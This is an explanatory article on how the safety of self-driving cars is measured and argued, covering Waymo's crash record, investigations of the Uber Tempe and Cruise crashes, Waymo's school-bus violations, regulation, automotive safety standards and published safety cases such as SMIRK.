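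Almost half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, which leaves fewer people to injure. Crashes with an empty car damaged only property 81% of the time, compared with 55% for occupied cars. If the empty cars had matched the occupied ones, crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome would have risen from 21 to about 29, and their rate would still be about two thirds below the human rate. Empty cars do reduce injuries per mile, but they also add traffic, and a passenger might prefer to know the risk per trip.

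Waymo also has remote staff who assist its cars. Any crash they help to avoid improves Waymo's crash record, so the record applies to cars with that support. It might not hold if the company had far fewer remote staff per car, or if a network failure cut many cars off from them at once.

### Why Tesla's figures are not comparable

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise, and it also runs a robotaxi service. A supervised system's crash rate measures the car and the driver together. If a system made a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver corrected 99 out of 100, the car would crash once every million miles, slightly less often than Waymo's driverless cars in the IIHS study. Without the driver, it would crash a hundred times as often.

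The driver can also make the system look worse. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), many drivers trust such systems too much. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and if they use it mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, comparing it with all human driving makes it look safer than it is.

A fair comparison of the robotaxi service with human drivers would need the miles driven without supervision, by city and month, and crashes classified the same way as human ones. Companies do not have to publish mileage. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for firms other than Waymo because those firms released little or no mileage data. For example, Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that was many or few.

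### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo drove its 271 million miles with more than one version of its software. A retrained network is a different system, and miles driven before the update are evidence of its safety only if there is good reason to believe the update did not make the car less safe.

Cumulative figures can hide a harmful update. If Waymo's injury crash rate had doubled at the start of April 2026, its cars would have driven about 220 million miles at the old rate and 51 million at the new one, and the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Waymo reported an 82% reduction at about 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. These steady figures make a large, lasting deterioration unlikely, but they could easily hide a smaller or shorter one.

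Separate figures for each year or version avoid this problem but are based on fewer crashes. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. There were only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, so the change could be anything from a 62% fall to an 18% rise, and the mix of cities also changed. Earlier studies found reductions of 64% and 55%, from which Teoh and colleagues conclude that the company has maintained its level of safety as its technology developed. Those studies used different methods, so they provide only rough support for this conclusion.

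Kalra and Paddock's approach can also be used to estimate how long it would take to check a new software version. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, ruling out a 50% increase takes about 37 million miles, which the whole fleet drives in about ten weeks. If the company updates its software more often than that, it never completes the test for any one version. The check takes much longer for serious crashes. Even a new version that had none would need 150 million miles to show that its rate was below 0.02 per million miles, which is roughly twice the old rate.

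Statisticians can combine evidence from before the update with the new miles using Bayes' rule. Let λ₀ be the old crash rate and λ₁ the rate if the update did serious harm. After k crashes in n miles,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\left(\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_1}\right)^k e^{(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)\,n},$$

where the odds are those of "no harm" against "serious harm". Suppose simulation and other tests make engineers 90% sure that the update did no harm, and they fear that otherwise it tripled the rate from 0.67 to 2.01 per million miles. If the cars then have two injury crashes in 3 million miles, as expected at the old rate, the odds rise from 9 to about 56, or 98% confidence. Engineers who started at 50% would reach only 86%.

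The old miles establish λ₀, but the starting confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the simulations and proofs discussed earlier. If a simulator does not reproduce the situations in which the new network fails, the 90% is too high, and so is any confidence calculated from it. The calculation also considers only two possibilities, and a 20% increase would be much harder to detect than a tripling.

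Releasing the new version to a few cars first limits the harm it can do but slows the test. Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars, according to Infobae. The whole fleet drives 3 million miles in less than a week, while 200 of those cars would take almost four months.

All these calculations assume that crashes happen independently. That is mostly true of human drivers, since one driver's mistake does not cause thousands of others to make it. But a fault in a software update is present in every car that runs the update, and an unusual event such as a flood may expose it in many cars on the same day. The intervals above do not account for such clusters of crashes, and a good record over years without a cluster is little evidence of how bad one would be.

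### What the record reveals about one network

A driving network's errors cause crashes only when the other safeguards fail to stop them. If the network makes q dangerous errors per mile and the safeguards miss a fraction m of them, they cause qm crashes per mile. A rate of one crash per million miles could therefore come from a network that makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles with safeguards that miss one in 1,000, or from a network that makes one every 100,000 miles with safeguards that miss one in ten.

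These two cars have the same crash rate, but a change in safeguards would affect them differently. If engineers moved the first network to a cheaper car whose safeguards missed one error in ten, that car would crash every 10,000 miles. Waymo's record therefore does not show that its network would be safe without the validation layer, the lidar or the remote staff. It also does not show whether end-to-end networks are safer than affordance-based ones, since Waymo's cars combine elements of both.

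Counting how often the safeguards step in would help separate q from m. If the validation layer begins to reject twice as many paths after an update, the network has probably become worse, even if the crash rate has not changed. Rejections are far more frequent than crashes, so engineers could see the change within days. They would still have to check that the layer had not changed, and the count would not include errors that the layer fails to recognise.

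Crash totals can also miss a specific fault, such as driving past stopped school buses, because most such violations don't cause a crash. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the Infobae article that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such edge cases. Finding these cases requires reading individual reports, as Teoh and colleagues did for 977 incidents. They consider this unsustainable as fleets grow, and recommend standard codes for crash type and damage, along with compulsory monthly mileage reports.

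## Investigations, recalls and approvals by regulators

Crash totals show how often a fleet crashes, but rarely why. By reconstructing a single failure, investigators can find out which safeguards failed and which earlier test might have exposed the weakness, though they can't derive a rate from it. Two federal agencies investigate such failures in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls, which for a self-driving car usually mean a software update.

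### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving at about 44 mph, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

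| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
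| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman from more than 100 metres away. But the software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, and discarded those positions whenever the type changed. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each apparently standing still or travelling along the road. Identifying her correctly as a pedestrian would not have fully solved the problem, because the software did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's previous positions, which it kept only while the type stayed the same.

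The car was about 50 metres away when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, ignoring any delay in the brakes, so a correct prediction at that point could still have prevented the crash.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for a second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act, but the car did not alert her when it began. By the time it ended, a collision was unavoidable, and in that case the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually rather than brake hard. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Removing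 the pause would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph under the old limit on how fast braking could build up, or to about 23 mph under the limit Uber adopted afterwards.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, and her account was streaming a television show. The investigators also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path under the best-case assumption of perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

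A track test using a dummy with a bicycle could have exposed the fault. Without the bicycle, the software might have kept classifying the dummy correctly as a pedestrian. Uber knew about the hazard, because it already trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies and taught them to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. Driving more miles was a poor substitute for such a test, since Uber's cars had covered that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

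After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions, account for crossings anywhere, and brake without the pause. When Uber simulated the crash again, the new version recognised the pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The update therefore handles this crash, but the engineers knew the case when they wrote it, so the result resembles a network's score on its own training data. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which reveals little about false alarms at 45 mph.

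### Cruise's pullover manoeuvre in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Koopman (2024) reconstructed these events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent.

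The software failed first at prediction. Almost five seds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, it had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they would collide. It lost track of her about a second after the other car struck her. She entered the Cruise car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact, and the software sent its braking command half a second too late. Exponent found that the car would have avoided her if it had braked immediately. The arithmetic supports this, since stopping from 18.4 mph in that distance takes a deceleration of about 5 m/s², or 7 m/s² if the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond.

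The collision-detection software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over out of traffic. It set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman about six metres at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped early only because her body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement.

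Pulling over was a fallback, like the safe responses that runtime monitors trigger. It was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software did not confirm this before moving the car. A fallback therefore needs its own validation, including for situations where the main system no longer tracks its surroundings correctly. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving. Koopman recommends that the car wait for remote staff after any collision. Waiting would block a lane, which Cruise had already been publicly criticized for doing.

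Scenario designers might never have thought of this sequence. Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked her. A tester could still test the same weakness by deleting a pedestrian from the software's list of objects just before a simulated impact and watching what the car does next. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so this was the kind of failure ISO 21448 covers.

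Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles, according to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower rate. The lower rate therefore fits the record poorly, although one collision can't rule it out.

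Cruise also stated that the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. Like Uber's simulation, this is the company's own claim about a case it already knew. The recall describes the problem as one that could follow a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", but Koopman notes that remote staff had first seen the woman on the car's bonnet. An update that dealt only with people lying on the road might miss other ways a person could end up under the car. In an earlier recall over articulated vehicles, described in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the company had also determined for itself that the problem would not recur.

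### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas and other US states require drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a media report of a Waymo car passing a stopped bus in Atlanta. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo's cars between the start of the school year and the company's recall in December, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

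Waymo finished installing the corrective software in November, but the violations continued. The Austin school district had counted about two dozen by January, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March.

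An incident on 12 January shows why a software update may not have been enough. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

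The car's first reaction was therefore correct. The failures were in the human check and in a design that let one wrong answer override a correct stop. Waymo could have tested for this weakness by showing its assistants images of school buses with known answers and counting their mistakes. It could also have required a second opinion before a car passes anything it has already treated as a possible school bus.

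The recall concerned cars that passed buses after slowing or stopping, so a short test could easily miss the defect. In a four-second simulation like NAVSIM's, a car that stops for the bus appears safe because the test ends before it moves off again. A useful test has to last until the bus retracts its stop arms. If these cars had the validation layer that Waymo describes, that layer also failed to block the illegal paths.

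In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, which was that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. The Austin counts do not obviously show this, since they rose only from 19 to about two dozen between the recall and January. Many of the 19 may have happened after the November update but before the December recall, or NHTSA may have counted many later cases.

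Waymo's cars committed two dozen violations in about five months, or roughly five a month. If an update had no effect, a full month of school without a violation would happen less than 1% of the time, so the school district could detect a useless fix within weeks by counting violations. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. At the earlier rate, its cars would have committed about 20 violations in April, May, September and October, so something has probably changed. The cause may not be the software, since Waymo could have retrained its remote assistants or changed its routes. Some violations may also have gone uncited.

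### A good crash record with a repeated violation

Waymo's fleet has injury crash rates far below those of human drivers, and its illegal passes of school buses hardly affect them. Even if one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child, two dozen passes would add only 0.024 expected injury crashes to the roughly 183 in Waymo's record. Neither eliminating these violations nor a tenfold increase in them would visibly change the crash rate.

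Waymo's chief safety officer told Claims Journal that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, and five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January. But neither the incident nor the district's count is enough to tell, because nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. Two dozen violations would be 1% of 2,400 encounters but 10% of 240. A comparison would also need the violation rate for human drivers.

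The violations would be unacceptable even if the cars committed them less often than human drivers. Every car in the fleet can repeat the error until the company corrects it, and children are more likely to be crossing at a stopped school bus than almost anywhere else on the road. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

### What crash reports leave out

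Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies, under a standing order, to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. These reports can quickly lead to an investigation. On 23 January 2026, Waymo reported that one of its cars had struck a child near a school, and NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The school-bus violations involved no crash, so the agency learned of them from the media. Much of the later evidence came from the school district, whose buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, but few other traffic rules have an outside observer of this kind.

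Crash reports also depend on what the company writes. Koopman found that Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after the crash, left out the dragging, and that only the 30-day report mentioned it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had not set out to mislead regulators. It found that Cruise staff had tried to show regulators the full video and expected them to notice the dragging themselves, but that poor internet connections had probably spoiled several of the showings. Koopman points out that a senior lawyer and the communications director had approved a draft that left out the dragging. An analyst who classified the crash from the early reports would have missed the failure that led to the recall.

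A collection of incident reports can also mislead investigators. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car hit something in only two, a bollard in one and a parked car in the other. Investigators would not have suspected from this list that the software could not follow a pedestrian across a road.

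Supervised systems are also harder to assess from crash reports, because an error that the driver corrects rarely leads to a crash. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is the main example. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, into cars that had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. The first investigation concerns whether the system detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras, which is the purpose of monitors for unfamiliar images. Testers could have looked for this weakness with closed-loop tests in low sun and fog, provided that they also counted the errors that drivers corrected.

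### Approval before deployment

American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. At the time of the Tempe crash, those standards included no test of how well software drives. The NTSB found that federal policy offered only general guidance, with no way to evaluate a driving system, and that companies could choose whether to publish a safety self-assessment.

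States could add conditions, but Arizona's were light. A company testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that, among other things, the cars met federal standards and could reach a safe state after a failure. The state had no process to check these statements. Companies that kept a person in the car, as Uber did, were exempt. California required permits, so it could intervene quickly. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, two days before the company paused its whole driverless fleet.

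In the United States, much of the government's scrutiny comes after deployment, and even a recall relies on the manufacturer's account of the defect and the remedy. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo's remedy about a year after the company installed it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, by which time the cars may be running quite different software.

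Under Europe's type-approval system, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle or system before the manufacturer can sell it. Much of this system rests on United Nations regulations, which many countries outside Europe also apply. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents with tests on a track and on public roads. One requirement is to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view of the car, a test Uber's software might well have failed if the pedestrian dummy had been pushing a bicycle.

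The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also accept simulation as evidence, but the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible, partly by comparing its results with physical tests. This requirement addresses the mismatch between simulator and track that Stocco and colleagues measured with their model car. When an update affects something the authority has approved, the manufacturer needs a new or extended approval. The authority can therefore question a fix before it reaches the road, but waiting for approval may delay an urgent one.

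Approval tests would not necessarily have caught the other failures. A standard set of track tests is unlikely to include a person trapped under the car, or a remote assistant who gives the wrong answer. The tests also involve few runs. If a car passes the same test 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To assess rarer failures, the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's own tests and the manufacturer's argument that they are sufficient.

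## Standards and safety cases

Four documents shape a manufacturer's argument that its car is safe. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers poor performance in a car that has no fault, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. They describe work to do and evidence to produce, but none specifies how often a network may miss a pedestrian.

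### ISO 26262 and the Swedish workshops

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. For each hazard, engineers rate how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, how well a driver could control the outcome, and how severe the harm could be. The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous work. The part on software requires engineers to inspect the code and measure how much of it their tests run. Neither step reveals much about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on its weights. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) assesses how well each requirement in that part applies to machine learning.

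*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops in which engineers from the Swedish vehicle industry, including Volvo's car and truck makers, assessed the standard. The participants were left unsure whether a network is a software unit or a larger component, whether engineers can treat its misclassifications like hardware failures, what full test coverage means for a network, and which measure of accuracy the requirements should use.

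ISO 26262 fits neural networks poorly, as a comparison with hardware shows. For the most critical functions, the standard aims for less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A network that processes ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in one out of 1,000 makes 36 errors in an hour of footage with pedestrians in view. A spare part also helps against random hardware failures, but an identical spare network would make the same error when given the same image.

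In 2017, Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners, of whom 29 agreed that their organisations found machine learning particularly hard to verify and validate, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. They concluded that the industry needed new standards rather than updates to ISO 26262. However, they recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey shows that practitioners did not know how to apply the standard, but not that nobody could apply it.

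### What the later standards answered

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, treats a misclassification as an insufficiency of the function rather than as a fault, such as a hardware failure. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a new type of road sign that requires drivers to stop. The sign is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is that the network was not trained on anything like it. As a result, the network fails to recognise the sign and the car drives on. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the same insufficiency causes no harm.

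The developer first looks for scenarios that cause such failures and changes the system until the risk is acceptable. The developer must also show that the remaining risk from scenarios nobody has thought of is acceptable, which is harder, and keep checking that estimate once the cars are in service.

Engineers can estimate the unknown part by counting the types of situation that have occurred exactly once. If 40 types occurred once in 10,000 recorded encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is roughly 40/10,000, or 0.4%. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide situations into types. The world also changes, and Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. When the scooters appeared, many training sets contained none, so a detector would generally classify the riders as pedestrians, although riders move much faster.

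ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from 2024, covers the development of AI components. Developers who follow it define each component's boundaries, check the quality and coverage of its training and test data, and monitor it in operation. Data checks therefore partly replace the code inspection used for ordinary software. This approach suits a pedestrian detector well, but in an end-to-end car the component is nearly the whole driving system.

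UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the complete product, including maintenance and operation. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It lists the topics the safety case must address, but leaves the design and most of the pass criteria to the developer. Koopman, whose reconstruction of the Cruise crash appears above, helped write it.

The workshops' question about accuracy remains open. A developer still has to choose a figure and justify it in the safety case.

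### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "on dry roads at up to 70 km/h, the car stops for any pedestrian in its path who is visible from 50 metres." Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones that they can support with evidence. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of half a second needs 33 metres to stop. It covers the other 17 metres in just under 0.9 seconds, so at ten images a second the network can miss the pedestrian in eight consecutive images and the car can still stop in time.

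| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops within 33 metres | Brake tests on a track | Worn tyres or a heavy load |
| The network never misses a pedestrian in more than eight images in a row | Continuous recordings from outside the training set | People unlike those in the recordings |
| The software predicts that the pedestrian will be in the car's path | Closed-loop and track tests | People who change direction |
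| The car notices when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD) | Recordings of rain, fog and dusk | Fog too light to trigger the monitor |

Engineers also have to argue that the sub-claims together are enough. In Tempe, Uber's test car detected the pedestrian early but killed her because it predicted her path wrongly. A safety case without the third row could have had excellent evidence for every other row and still missed this fault.

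### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish a full safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents one for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The safety case follows AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learning components. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the trained network and its integration into the system. Together they produce 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

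SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder like SelfOracle's checks whether the object resembles the training data, and the car brakes fully only if it does.

The ODD is very small. It covers rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at speeds of up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. The pedestrian must also be upright, which excludes someone who has fallen onto the road.

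The requirements address two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it might brake for something else, which the driver can't prevent. The network must identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance that concerned a different system, so the support for it comes from their later check in simulation that it was adequate.

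The data had to be relevant to the ODD, complete, balanced and accurate. For instance, they had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. The team generated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones, and used each figure and shape in only one of the three data sets. To check the balance, they compared the proportions of men, women and children across all the data with Swedish accident figures. But they trained the network on only three of the human figures, two men and a woman in office or casual clothes. The only child figure appeared solely in the final verification data, along with a woman in business clothes and a male construction worker.

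Engineers from a project partner that had not helped develop the network ran the final verification. The table gives their results.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
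| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone had too many false detections. The autoencoder fixed this by rejecting all the simple shapes, but it also rejected people. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses. That ratio is a poor guide to real roads because the team decided how many shapes to include. Which people the autoencoder rejected matters more than the ratio.

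Of the additional misses, 2,546 (92%) were images of the construction worker, presumably because his clothes differed from the office and casual wear in the autoencoder's training data. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. If the worker made up a third of the pedestrian images at that range, as the identical scenes for each figure imply, SMIRK missed him in almost 9% of his images there. That exceeds the 7% limit, and construction workers often stand on roads. Borg and colleagues show that SMIRK meets its requirements for children, whom they call the most troublesome group, but they do not check whether it meets them for the worker.

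SMIRK also permanently ignores any object the autoencoder has rejected, which could make the problem worse. An ordinary miss delays braking by a tenth of a second, but if the autoencoder rejects a pedestrian on the first image, the car never brakes for that person.

The fourth requirement has two conflicting limits. The specification allows more than one miss in at most 1% of the five-image sequences, but the results table allows it in 3%. SMIRK's result of 2.3% meets only the looser limit. The discrepancy may be a drafting slip, but a safety case should not contain two limits for one requirement.

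The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. Both counted as passes because the test required only that the car start to brake. In one collision, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting her. Immediate braking at 8 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 3.4 m/s. The team reported a braking delay of zero, but they measured it from when the radar raised the alarm, so it excludes any delay in the alarm itself. The safety case covers only the learned component, not the radar.

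SMIRK never braked for a simple shape in 13 scenarios or in 13 slightly altered versions of them. With no failures in these 26 tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator puts nothing beside its roads unless a script adds it, so its images contained hardly any of the objects that a real camera would record. They had to add cylinders to the training images before the network could tell people from simple shapes. An early version of the autoencoder examined the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not detect the shapes. The final version examines only the area around the detected object, so its results are not evidence that SMIRK would detect when it has left its ODD. The team warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

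### The case for an end-to-end car

The British company Wayve uses a single network, AV2.0, for the whole driving task. Its engineers therefore can't claim that a detector finds pedestrians in time or that a predictor predicts their paths correctly. They can still make claims about the brakes and the behaviour of the whole car, for example that the car stops for a crossing pedestrian in every class of scenario in its ODD. The evidence for such a claim comes from closed-loop simulation, track tests and road driving.

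Claims about the whole car address its safety more directly than claims about components, but they need more testing because each test covers only one scenario. If a detector passes its tests on 100,000 images, engineers can use that result in many scenarios. Retraining an end-to-end network also puts all its behaviour in doubt, whereas replacing a detector leaves the evidence about the brakes and the controller's rules intact. Engineers can still make some claims about components if they add a separate checker, such as the geometric obstacle detector in Perception Simplex.

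*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the argument by stages of work instead of parts of the car. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby in which engineers must also write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and either refute them or accept them as remaining risks. The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The arguments supporting it cover five stages for requirements, six for verification and validation, and four for the period after release. For each of these 15 stages, engineers argue that the people, tools, methods, materials (such as training data) and working environment are adequate, and add a claim about how they measured each of the five. This produces at least 150 smaller arguments.

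The team applied the framework to AV2.0 and published three of its 15 worksheets. These three cover the materials for the requirements, the people who do the testing, and the methods used after release. The evidence consists of document names. For instance, the claim that suitable people run the tests relies on their CVs and a report that checks their qualifications. The worksheets contain no test results or defeaters, so readers can't tell from them whether the car drives well.

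Chen and colleagues say the framework ensures exhaustive coverage of safety arguments. It may cover every stage of the work, but a team with qualified testers and an audited process could still overlook a hazard, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Chen and colleagues also describe their mostly qualitative measurements as insufficient for complex evidence.

Six of the seven authors work at the University of Warwick and one works at Wayve, so the study is a collaboration with the developer, not an independent assessment. The worksheets also measure the quality of training data with OASISS, a scoring method that four of the authors helped develop.

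### Waymo's release decisions

Waymo's published process for deciding whether to release new software aims for the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase also used in the ISO standards. The company assesses the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the service separately. It uses hazard analysis, staged tests of collision avoidance, large-scale simulation and data from the road, and its safety staff weigh the results together instead of relying on one score. For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its car with a model of a driver who is always sober and attentive, a stricter benchmark than the average driver in its crash statistics.

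Waymo describes its methods publicly but does not publish the complete safety case with the results for each software version. SMIRK's safety case is fully published, but the system will never be used to carry people. Waymo's crash record provides outside support for its safety argument, which the published part of Wayve's argument lacks. But mileage accumulates too slowly to validate each new version, so a release decision must rely mainly on the unpublished evidence. The school-bus update, which at first failed to stop the violations, shows that such a decision can be wrong.

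### Arguments written to fit a conclusion

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them know the conclusion before they start. A company that wants to release a car looks for evidence that the car is safe, and a tidy diagram can make a weak argument look thorough. Chen and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who points out that the usual notation shows an argument's structure without testing whether its content is true. They also note that engineers sometimes draw the diagram afterwards to justify decisions already made.

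The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

Independent review is the usual answer, but it works only if the reviewers look for problems. SMIRK had a separate verification team, formal inspections of its requirements and data specifications, and academic peer review. The verification team, whose members belonged to the same project, still concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, despite the construction worker and the two limits for missed images. Because the partners were worried about liability, the SMIRK team removed most traces of who had contributed what, which makes it harder for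 outsiders to judge how independent the verification was. However, the team published its results in enough detail for anyone to find these problems. In countries with type approval, an authority can also demand evidence that isn't public.

Written defeaters show reviewers where a safety case is weak. One for SMIRK could be "the autoencoder rejects people whose clothes were not in the training data." To refute it, the team would have had to look at the worker's results separately. But the developer's own engineers usually write the defeaters, and they may overlook the same things as before. An outside reviewer with the right to add defeaters, and to keep them open until evidence refutes them, would be a stronger safeguard.

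UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can contradict a claim while the cars are in service. Suppose the claim is that the car detects pedestrians too late in at most one encounter in 1,000. Engineers would then expect no more than 10 late detections in 10,000 encounters. If the claim is true and the errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is below 1%. Engineers who counted 20 would have to correct the claim or the car, possibly long before anyone was hurt. For an end-to-end car without a detector, they could count late or unusually hard braking near pedestrians instead.

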